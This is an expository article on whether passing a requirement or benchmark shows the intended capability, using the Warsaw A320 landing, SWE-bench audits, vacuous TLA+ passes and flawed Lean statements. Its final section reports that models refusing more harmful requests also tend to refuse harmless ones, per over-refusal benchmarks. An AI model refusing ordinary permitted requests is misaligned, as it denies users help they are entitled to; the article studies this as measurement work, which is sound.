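# Evidence That Meeting a Requirement Indicates the Intended Capability

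## Requirements, targets and the claim that links them

People who want a capability often cannot observe it directly, so they specify a condition they can check. A company that wants reliable software requires it to pass a suite of tests. A laboratory that wants an AI system able to reason reports the system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The condition is the *requirement*, and the capability or result it is meant to indicate is the *target*. The *validity claim* linking them is that meeting the requirement indicates the target, for a stated use and population of systems, people or situations. This claim can be false even when people check the requirement correctly. Software engineering, psychological testing, medicine and AI evaluation have each developed ways to test such claims.

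### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), describes the landing second by second.

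The A320 had wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing after landing and destroy its lift. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous if they deploy fully in flight, so the designers let them operate only when sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground. For the spoilers, this meant that either a load of at least 6,300 kg had compressed the shock absorber on each of the two main landing gear legs, or the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, only the first condition counted. The crew could not override either rule.

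The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and kept their speed high. They passed 50 feet at 159 knots with a tailwind, when the recommended speed for the aircraft's weight was 130. They held the aircraft banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The recorders registered the left leg's touchdown 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The wheel brakes took effect about 4 seconds after that. The aircraft was still moving at 72 knots when it reached the end of the runway.

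The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the design of the braking system among the factors that worsened the outcome. It found the aircraft serviceable. The spoilers and reversers operated as their written conditions required.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, the aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman (1996) calculated why the conditions stayed false for so long. The two legs needed 6.3 tonnes each, or about 12.6 tonnes pressing on the runway. At 149 knots, when the nose wheel came down, the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of about 59 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Even with the wings level, braking would have started about 4 seconds late. The light load, worn tyres and some 3 mm of standing water also made the tyres aquaplane, sliding on the water without spinning up, so the spoilers' alternative condition failed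 as well. Spoilers put weight on the wheels, but the logic kept them retracted until enough weight was already there.

### What has to be true of the world

The Warsaw landing has since become a teaching example in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. The example belongs to a scheme that Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed in the 1990s. Zave dates its mature form to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", which the two published in January 1997. In the same year Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, set out its three kinds of statement:

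- *R* describes a condition in the world that the customer wants to bring about.
- *S* describes how the machine must behave, using only events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings, such as a sensor switching on.
- *K* describes what is true of the world whatever the machine does. (Jackson's own letter in this paper is *E*, for environment.)

The three belong together in one formula:

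S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". Anyone who grants S and K can deduce R without knowing anything further about the world.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, which comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor. Once the motor is off, the car rises a further 8 inches, so a controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the car instead coasts for 12 inches, the same controller still satisfies S, but the car stops nearly 4 inches above the floor.

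Jackson and Zave reserve "requirement" for R, but testers and benchmark builders tend to use it for the thing they check. From here on, we use it in the second sense, so S is the requirement and R is the target. K contains the assumptions that the validity claim depends on.

The requirement for the reversers at Warsaw was to unlock them when, and only when, a sufficient load had compressed both shock absorbers. The target was to have them available when, and only when, the aircraft was on the runway. The assumption linking the two was that an aircraft compresses both shock absorbers on the runway but not in the air. The system met the requirement, but for 9 seconds the aircraft was on the runway without enough load to compress both shock absorbers, so the reversers were unavailable and the target was not met.

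According to the Main Commission, the reversers depended on shock absorber compression alone, and wheel speed was only a second way of triggering the spoilers. The reversers stayed locked because an assumption about load was false. The spoilers stayed down because that assumption and another about wheel spin failed at the same moment, which is harder to foresee than either failure alone. Textbook versions usually attribute the fault to a slightly different assumption. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the designers may have relied on the wheels turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in the university course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write the reverser case in symbols with that same assumption as the false line. Both sources are right to look for the error in K, but the reversers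 did not depend on wheel speed.

The assumption about load held for the landings that the designers had in mind. By Leyman's calculation, the logic worked at airspeeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots in windshear and Airbus's own manual allowed 15, which left margins of 3 and 8 knots. Flight 2904 was 29 knots above the normal approach speed, outside the range in which the assumption held.

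The failure of K also does not explain the whole accident. Leyman estimated that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop and had 2,830 available. If one main leg and the nose gear had been enough to trigger the logic, as on the later A330 and A340, it would have needed 2,745 metres. It would have needed 2,225 metres if airspeed and tailwind had been within Lufthansa's limits, and about 2,350 metres if there had been no aquaplaning. Any one of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. Some of the inputs are Leyman's own estimates, so the distances are approximate, but the differences are large enough to support his view that singling out one cause is not worthwhile.

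### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether a system meets the requirement, from *validation*, which is checking whether the requirement was the right one for the purpose. A *conformance check* is a procedure for deciding whether a system meets the requirement as written, so it belongs to verification.

Easterbrook's draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?* (2004) draws the line between verification and validation a little differently. It adds a second step to verification, showing that S would deliver R if the assumptions hold. Validation then asks whether the developers found and understood all the relevant goals and all the relevant facts about the world. On either account, validation must establish whether K is true, so the difference matters less than it may seem. Easterbrook notes that checking a program against a precise specification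 can be entirely objective, and perhaps automatic. Checking K cannot be entirely objective or automatic because, as Godfrey and colleagues explain, mathematics can prove things about a model of the world, but only observation can show that the model is correct. For example, bench tests of the A320's braking logic could not have shown how much weight rests on the wheels at 149 knots.

Easterbrook's example is a door that unlocks when someone enters a valid password. The target is to keep unauthorised people out, and the assumption is that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them private. This may well be true in an office, but in a care home where residents forget and share their passwords, the same program no longer protects the building, even though it still meets its specification. A validity claim therefore has to specify a use and a population, and evidence from an office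 does not by itself support the claim for a care home.

At Warsaw the aircraft was on the ground but the signal for it was missing. An assumption can also fail in the opposite direction, when the signal is present without the condition it stands for. Van Lamsweerde describes a car whose software releases the handbrake when engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to set off. But air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release while the driver wants to stay put.

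Both errors can occur in benchmarks for AI systems. A model that can do the task may lose marks because it mishandles a strict answer format, and a model may gain marks because the questions were in its training data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) discuss both problems in *Measuring what Matters* and report that 21.1% of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed require some kind of structured output.

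### Indicating the target and producing it

People who say that a requirement "tracks" a capability may mean that meeting the requirement is evidence of the capability, or that making a system meet the requirement will improve the capability. The first claim can be true when the second is false. For example, a high thermometer reading is good evidence of fever, but cooling the thermometer does not help the patient.

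One claim is that meeting the requirement *indicates* the target. This means that, among models or patients that nobody has altered to meet the requirement, those that meet it tend to have the capability. Someone can test this without intervening, by comparing results on the requirement with an independent measure of the target. The other claim is that making a system meet the requirement *produces* the target. This claim is causal, and a correlation among unaltered systems is weak support for it, because a system may be able to pass without gaining the capability. For example, students do better in an examination if they learn the subject, but also if they obtain the questions beforehand. Drug trials face the same difficulty when they use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that takes the place of the outcome that matters to patients.

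The A320 depended on both claims. One was that compressed shock absorbers indicated contact with the runway, and in ordinary landings they did. If a mechanic had wired the switches shut, the signal would always have been true and would no longer have indicated contact. The other claim was that a controller built to its specification would brake the aircraft in time.

Which claim someone needs depends on the decision. A buyer choosing among finished models needs only the first claim, because the score only has to sort those models correctly. A developer who trains a model until it reaches a given score and then announces that it has the capability needs the second claim.

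There is a further gap when the target lies in people and not in the system at all. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that users of generative AI usually want an improvement in what a person can do, which they call utility. In simplified form:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of measurements of one person's capability, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they retain. U measures lasting change if "before" means the person's ability before they ever used the system, and the value of the assistance if it means what the same person can do unaided at the same moment. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a vendor selling a coding assistant to a company with 5,000 engineers based on an 89% benchmark score and tickets closed 32% faster. Both figures could be accurate while junior engineers lose skills that the company will need later. The case for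 measuring U directly is strong where the purpose is learning, but weaker where a company simply wants the work done and does not mind who, or what, can do it. The paper also gathers 28 real deployments, but these are cases in which scores and usefulness diverged, so they show that the gap exists but not how common it is.

### Targets that nobody can observe

People can see whether a lift has stopped level with the floor, but they can't see "reasoning" in the same way, so there is no obvious standard for checking a claim that a test measures it. Psychologists faced this problem with traits such as personality. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, 1955) addressed attributes that no single measurement can define. It proposed spelling out what the theory of the attribute predicts (what the attribute should correlate with, which groups should differ in it,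 and what should change it) and then checking whether the scores match those predictions. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure.

Bean and colleagues apply the idea to AI by separating a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The links between the three are assumptions, and so belong to K. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare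 results.

Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. Narrower kinds of support were less common, with 35.2% comparing the benchmark with others for similar phenomena and 31.2% comparing it with a more realistic setting. These percentages are best treated as approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

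Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, added in 1989 that validity belongs to an interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Many discussions of benchmarks still miss this. Calling a benchmark "valid" is incomplete without saying for which interpretation and use. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because calculators are forbidden. The same score may be sound evidence about competition problems and poor evidence about calculation with large numbers. A validity argument sets out the steps from score to decision, which makes such assumptions explicit so that people can test them.

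Different kinds of evidence test different steps. The right-hand column below gives a version of each for the A320's braking logic.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | On the A320 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance check | Does the system meet the requirement as written? | Simulate a load on both legs and see whether the reversers unlock |
| Agreement with other measures | Do independent measures of the target give the same answer? | Compare the shock absorber signal with the radio altimeter |
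| Prediction | Do results forecast what happens later or elsewhere? | Use dry-runway tests to forecast stopping distances in rain |
| Outcome data | Do people get the result they want in actual use? | Collect braking delays from airline landings in all weathers |
| Experiment on the measure | If someone changes the measure, does the outcome change with it? | Trigger on one main leg and the nose gear, then measure stopping distance |
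| Ablation | Does the result depend on this input or component? | Disconnect the wheel-speed signal and see whether the spoilers still extend |
| Composition test | Do parts that each meet their own requirement also work together? | Land at the highest speed the manual allows, with full flaps, on a wet runway |

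## What a passed conformance check proves

Passing a conformance check proves only that the work meets the written requirement. How strongly this indicates the intended capability depends on how often good and bad work each pass the check.

Suppose people submit 1,000 programs to a company, and half of them do what the company needs. Its test suite passes 99% of the good programs and 50% of the bad ones, so 495 good programs and 250 bad ones pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a program is good only from 50% to about 66%, even though the suite rejects almost no good programs. If the suite passed only 5% of the bad programs, 495 of the 520 programs that passed would be good, or about 95%.

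Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of good work ÷ pass rate of bad work)

The fraction in brackets is about 2 for the lax suite and about 20 for the strict one. It depends on the submitters as well as the tests. If submitters learn what the suite checks and get bad programs through 90% of the time, the fraction falls to 1.1, and a pass raises the probability that a program is good only from 50% to about 52%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one program in ten is good, a pass on the strict suite raises the probability to about 69%.

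| Good work that passes | Bad work that passes | Probability of good work after a pass | Probability of good work after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 99% | 5% | 95% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

(All rows assume that half of the submissions are good.)

The last row describes a suite that rejects 40% of good programs. A pass is still strong evidence that a program is good, but a failure is weak evidence that it is bad, because 30% of the programs that fail are good.

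A check can accept bad work or reject good work. It can also pass vacuously, meaning nothing in the work could have made it fail. All three errors occur in widely used benchmarks.

### Tests that reject good work or accept bad work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a real bug report or feature request and the code from before the fix. The model then writes a change to the code. The change passes if it succeeds on hidden tests from the project. Some of these tests fail on the old code, while others check that the change has not broken anything. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers on each, and discarding the faulty ones.

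Some faults survived the review. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated that 5–10% of the whole set was faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4%:

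- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of implementation that the task description did not mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description had not asked for.
- Another 5.1% had other faults.

One of the narrow cases is a task to change pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, so that it takes account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. A correct solution that uses any other name fails at the import, before any test of its behaviour runs. In one of the wide cases, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three separate problems in one function. The tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one.

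The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors drew from those that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, well above Brand and Denain's estimate. If nobody could legitimately pass those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, compared with the best reported score at the time of 80.9%.

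OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks of this kind that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify. The model recalled in its written reasoning that the Django project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. When a test requires an arbitrary detail, a model that saw the real fix in training has an advantage over one that works out a correct fix for itself, so a pass is better evidence of memory than of skill.

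OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

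This second audit again found overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions. It also found descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour, and tests with low coverage, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The earlier audit was unlikely to find this fault because the auditors started from failures, and lax tests produce passes. Even 9.4% may be too low, since the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged. Maintainers' reviews of code that passed its tests are a form of outcome data, and a more direct way to look for bad work that was accepted.

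### Vacuous passes

A system that never accepts a request satisfies the rule "every request receives a reply", so it would pass a check of that rule, but the pass would be worthless. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this kind of pass occurs when language models write formal specifications. TLA+ is a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once, such as databases spread over several machines. Its model checker explores every state the described system can reach and reports whether any of them violates a listed property.

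In the benchmark, a model translates an English description of a system into TLA+. Bisharat and colleagues tested three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on 100 systems each. The model checker passed 30 of the 300 results, or 10.0%. But the benchmark supplies only the names of the properties to check, and the model being tested writes their definitions. In nine of the 30 passes, the system never left its starting state, although all the reference systems do. In nine others, the only property checked was a type invariant, a condition such as "the hour is a whole number from 1 to 12", which held by construction and ruled out no behaviour of interest. That left 12 substantive passes, or 4.0% of the 300 results.

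The same check also rejected good work. It required each specification to use the exact names in the benchmark's configuration file, which the models had not seen. Most of the three models' failures were well-formed specifications with the wrong names. When the researchers supplied the names and ran the models again, the pass rate rose to 18.7%. Guessing the names is part of the target capability if the specification has to fit into an existing project, but it hardly matters if someone wants a correct model of a new system.

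Testers look for vacuous passes by *mutation testing*. They take a program that passes its tests, make many copies, each with one small planted fault, such as an "and" changed to an "or" or a "less than" to a "less than or equal to", and run the tests on each copy. A good suite fails nearly all of them, and a copy that still passes points to behaviour that the suite does not cover. However, some changes do not affect what the program does, so no test could catch them, and someone has to identify and exclude them. Planted faults may also differ from the mistakes that programmers and models make.

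Even one planted fault can expose a check that does nothing. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a language model repairs chip designs and free software then tries to prove the repaired design correct. During development, a design with a known bug passed. The properties to be proved were in a separate module, linked to the design by a `bind` command, and the software had discarded that module without warning. With no properties left to violate, any design would have passed. When Tran wrote the same properties directly into the faulty design, the software rejected it and produced a counterexample.

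Precautions against vacuity can also cause errors. Tran's system accepted a proof only if the software could also show that the design reached certain states. For an 8-bit counter, one of these was the maximum value, 255, which takes at least 256 steps to reach. The search stopped before then, so the system classed a correct repair as vacuous and rejected it in all five runs.

Bisharat and colleagues also report what they call a mutation test, which changes the property rather than the system. They replaced each safety condition with TRUE, reran the model checker, and counted a pass as meaningful if the second run failed. Five passes met that standard, which gives the paper's lowest success rate, 1.7%. This figure is hard to interpret because every system satisfies TRUE. The replacement cannot by itself produce a violation, so those five runs must have failed for some other reason. The 4.0%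 figure is a better guide to how many passes were substantive.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof assistants such as Lean run the strictest conformance checks in use. People or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement holds in every case it covers, which no finite number of tests could establish.

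A passed kernel check does not show that the formal statement says what its author meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that it also does not show that the original problem was correct, or that the software around the kernel reports the result properly. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug allowed one command to report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug.

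Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, document a misstatement in FormalSLT, a Lean project on the theory of statistical learning. The theorem concerns a running total of random amounts, such as a gambler's winnings. Let X_k be the amount won in round k, and let F_k be everything known before that round. The mathematics calls for two conditions:

- X_k is known once round k is over. In technical terms, it is measurable with respect to F_{k+1}.
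- E[X_k | F_k] = 0, which means that, given everything known before the round, the expected winnings are zero.

Bets on a fair coin meet both conditions. But the Lean version required X_k to be measurable with respect to F_k, so the gambler had to know the result before the round began. The expected value of a known quantity is the quantity itself, so E[X_k | F_k] = X_k. The fair-game condition sets this expected value to zero, so X_k = 0 in every round, and the theorem applied only to games in which no money changed hands.

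Lean had correctly accepted the proof, since it established the statement as written. The project's developers later corrected the condition in a change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS". Reading the theorem alone might not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was in the definitions behind it. The project had 119 Lean files at that point, and about ten declarations in them determined what the theorem meant.

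Sometimes the mistake is in the source. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, wrote in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in that form. But a 1996 paper contained a harder version, which the proof did not appear to address. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in the easier version, which made it a consequence of a known result, though nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

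Misstatements are common enough to affect scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 defects that a machine could prove. Half came from a single benchmark whose files declared axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. The total also counts a defect more than once if several versions share it. One benchmark encoded "N is the smallest period of this word" as "no number below N is a period". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and any statement could be proved from them.

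Defects can also lower scores. Two AI provers scored zero on 20 problems whose formal statements were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three of the problems and the other solved two.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives a more detailed count for a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misstatements. An audit of 100 statements that they had set aside for comparing models found 14 that did not match their sources. Four of these were impossible to prove, seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could have earned a model undeserved credit. But the maintainers also report that when an automated prover seems to settle a statement in the collection, inspection usually reveals a misstatement.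 Both findings can hold, as in the Bayesian example, because genuine solutions to open problems are so rare that even a few accidentally easy statements can account for most of the apparent successes.

The proportion varies between collections and will change as provers improve. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures that one system had resolved in a different collection and found no misstatements, but that the remaining conjectures likely include some.

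AI systems can do part of the reviewing. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, 110 of them misaligned with their sources. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% correctly, compared with the 56% it would have scored by answering "misaligned" every time. Another AI model proposed the reference answers, and a person reviewed only the uncertain ones, so some of those answers may be wrong. This accuracy is useful for finding statements that an expert should read, but too low to replace the expert.

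### How often benchmark papers offer evidence

Bean and colleagues provide the broadest view of how often researchers test validity claims. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for terms related to language-model benchmarks, which left 2,189. A language model reduced these to 522, and expert reviewers selected 445 by hand. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it was meant to measure and its tasks, scoring and claims.

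As the previous section noted, 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, on a generous count. The benchmarks needed strong evidence of this kind, because fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and 28.5% consisted entirely of artificial ones. In 12.3%, all the items came from easily available data. Exact matching with a reference answer was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3%. Of the papers, 32.4% compared models with people.

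Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, the first four of which concern the contents of a benchmark:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, and measure its components separately.
2. Control for other abilities that affect the score. If a benchmark requires a strict answer format, for example, test the ability to follow that format on its own. (Some benchmarks of visual understanding have the opposite problem, because models can answer the questions without the images, as ablation tests show.)
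3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and check their quality.
4. When reusing an older dataset, document the changes and compare results on both versions.

Checking each item is sound advice, but it does not guarantee a good benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. Later auditors found more problems, partly because they could study how strong models failed, information that did not exist when the benchmark was new.

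### When a cheap check is enough

Anyone can rerun a conformance check at little cost and get the same answer, which is an advantage over expert judgement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contrasts automatic proof checking with First Proof, a project where human experts grade AI-written proofs. First Proof's second round needed thirty referees for 39 submissions, and every new AI system will require the same effort again. Referees can judge novelty and clarity, which a proof checker cannot, but few organisations could afford them for every version of every model.

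A simple check is also good at ruling things out, provided that it tests a condition necessary for the target. Text that is not valid TLA+ cannot be a correct specification, so the parser, which checks only grammar, eliminated 61 of the 300 outputs in Bisharat and colleagues' study. Passing the parser was much weaker evidence of correctness, since fewer than one in seven of the remaining outputs also passed the model checker. By contrast, a function called `get_annotation` was not necessary for reading type hints, so failing a test that required it proved nothing about the fix.

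In some cases, the condition is the target, so no inference is needed. A person who wants to know whether a conjecture is true has the answer once Lean's kernel accepts a proof or a refutation of a correct formal statement. Adamczewski and Bloom applied this principle in a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can settle 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A program called Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in an environment that the AI system cannot alter. Bloom reviewed the statements that the team had translated by machine. A reader still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and its protective software, and the statements.

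Writing the statement before anyone has a proof gives further protection, because nobody can adjust it to fit the result. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, the *Formal Conjectures* collection already contained a formal version of the problem, and a Lean proof of that version confirmed the result.

Of the five AI systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of the conjectures and the others settled none. The successes are certain, but the failures are harder to interpret, because a system may find a correct argument and be unable to express it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's library. A successful proof also may not contain an important new idea, since a small change to a known method may be enough to solve a famous problem. A proof that passes the kernel's check therefore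 establishes whether a conjecture is true, but judging how good an AI system is at mathematical research requires other evidence as well.

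## Agreement with other measures

Another way to test a validity claim is to compare the requirement with other measures of the same target. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. This agreement is called *convergent validity*. Agreement alone is not enough, because the same models may do just as well on history quizzes, and then the scores may reflect general ability rather than mathematical ability. *Discriminant validity* therefore requires measures of different concepts to agree less than measures of the same concept.

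Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

### A matrix of concepts and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the terms "convergent validity" and "discriminant validity". According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske wanted to give researchers a practical procedure, which earlier work on construct validity had lacked. Researchers measure several concepts, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

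Suppose a school measures its pupils' arithmetic and reading, each with a written test and a teacher's rating. The figures below are invented.

| | Arithmetic, test | Reading, test | Arithmetic, teacher | Reading, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, test | (0.90) | | | |
| Reading, test | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Arithmetic, teacher | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Reading, teacher | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.82) |

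The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which express how closely a measure agrees with itself on repetition. Campbell and Fiske's criteria, as *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists them for a study of factory ergonomics, require these to be the highest in the table. The other figures are read as follows:

- **Same concept, different methods.** The test and the teacher agree at 0.60 on arithmetic and 0.55 on reading, which is evidence of convergent validity.
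- **Different concepts, different methods.** These correlations are 0.25 and 0.28, lower than 0.55 and 0.60, as they should be.
- **Different concepts, same method.** The two written tests correlate at 0.45, which is also low enough. The two teachers' ratings correlate at 0.70, which is too high.

A teacher's rating of a pupil's arithmetic agrees better with the same teacher's rating of the pupil's reading than with the pupil's score on an arithmetic test. The teacher's general impression of the pupil probably affects both ratings. Someone could detect this only by comparing the ratings with results from a second method, such as the test.

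### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to AI. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias and privacy. Few if any of these benchmarks had been validated, so there was no trusted standard to compare a new one with. Instead, they grouped benchmarks said to measure similar concepts and compared agreement within groups with agreement between them.

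They first excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings of the models were unreliable. Four barely separated the best model from the median one. In the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. One of these was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. Models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

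For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair. For 37 of them they could also analyse answers to individual questions, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i))

Here θ_m is the model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this equation twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict held-out answers. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

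The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
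| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly. Many of the correlations were near or below zero for refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities.

Weak agreement between benchmarks can mean that some of them are bad or that the concept has several parts. The bias group includes tests of whether a model relies on stereotypes, whether its moral judgements change with a character's gender, and whether it can treat groups differently when the context calls for it. A model could do well on one and badly on another. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate. Correlations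 cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, a good score on one bias benchmark is poor evidence of a good score on another, so a claim that a model is "unbiased" has to specify the kind of bias.

Capability benchmarks agreed well with others meant to measure the same concept, but they agreed equally well with benchmarks for different concepts, except for summarisation. A single ability predicted answers to a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicted answers to two reasoning benchmarks, so the benchmarks could not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. High scores on both therefore do not show that a model has two separate strengths.

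This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same. Vocabulary and shoe size are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. The models in this study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the researchers did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts. Differences between reasoning and knowledge might appear among models of similar general ability.

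### Where discrimination succeeded

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks, which use harmless requests, to detect this failure. In Desai and colleagues' data, scores on the two kinds of benchmark had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

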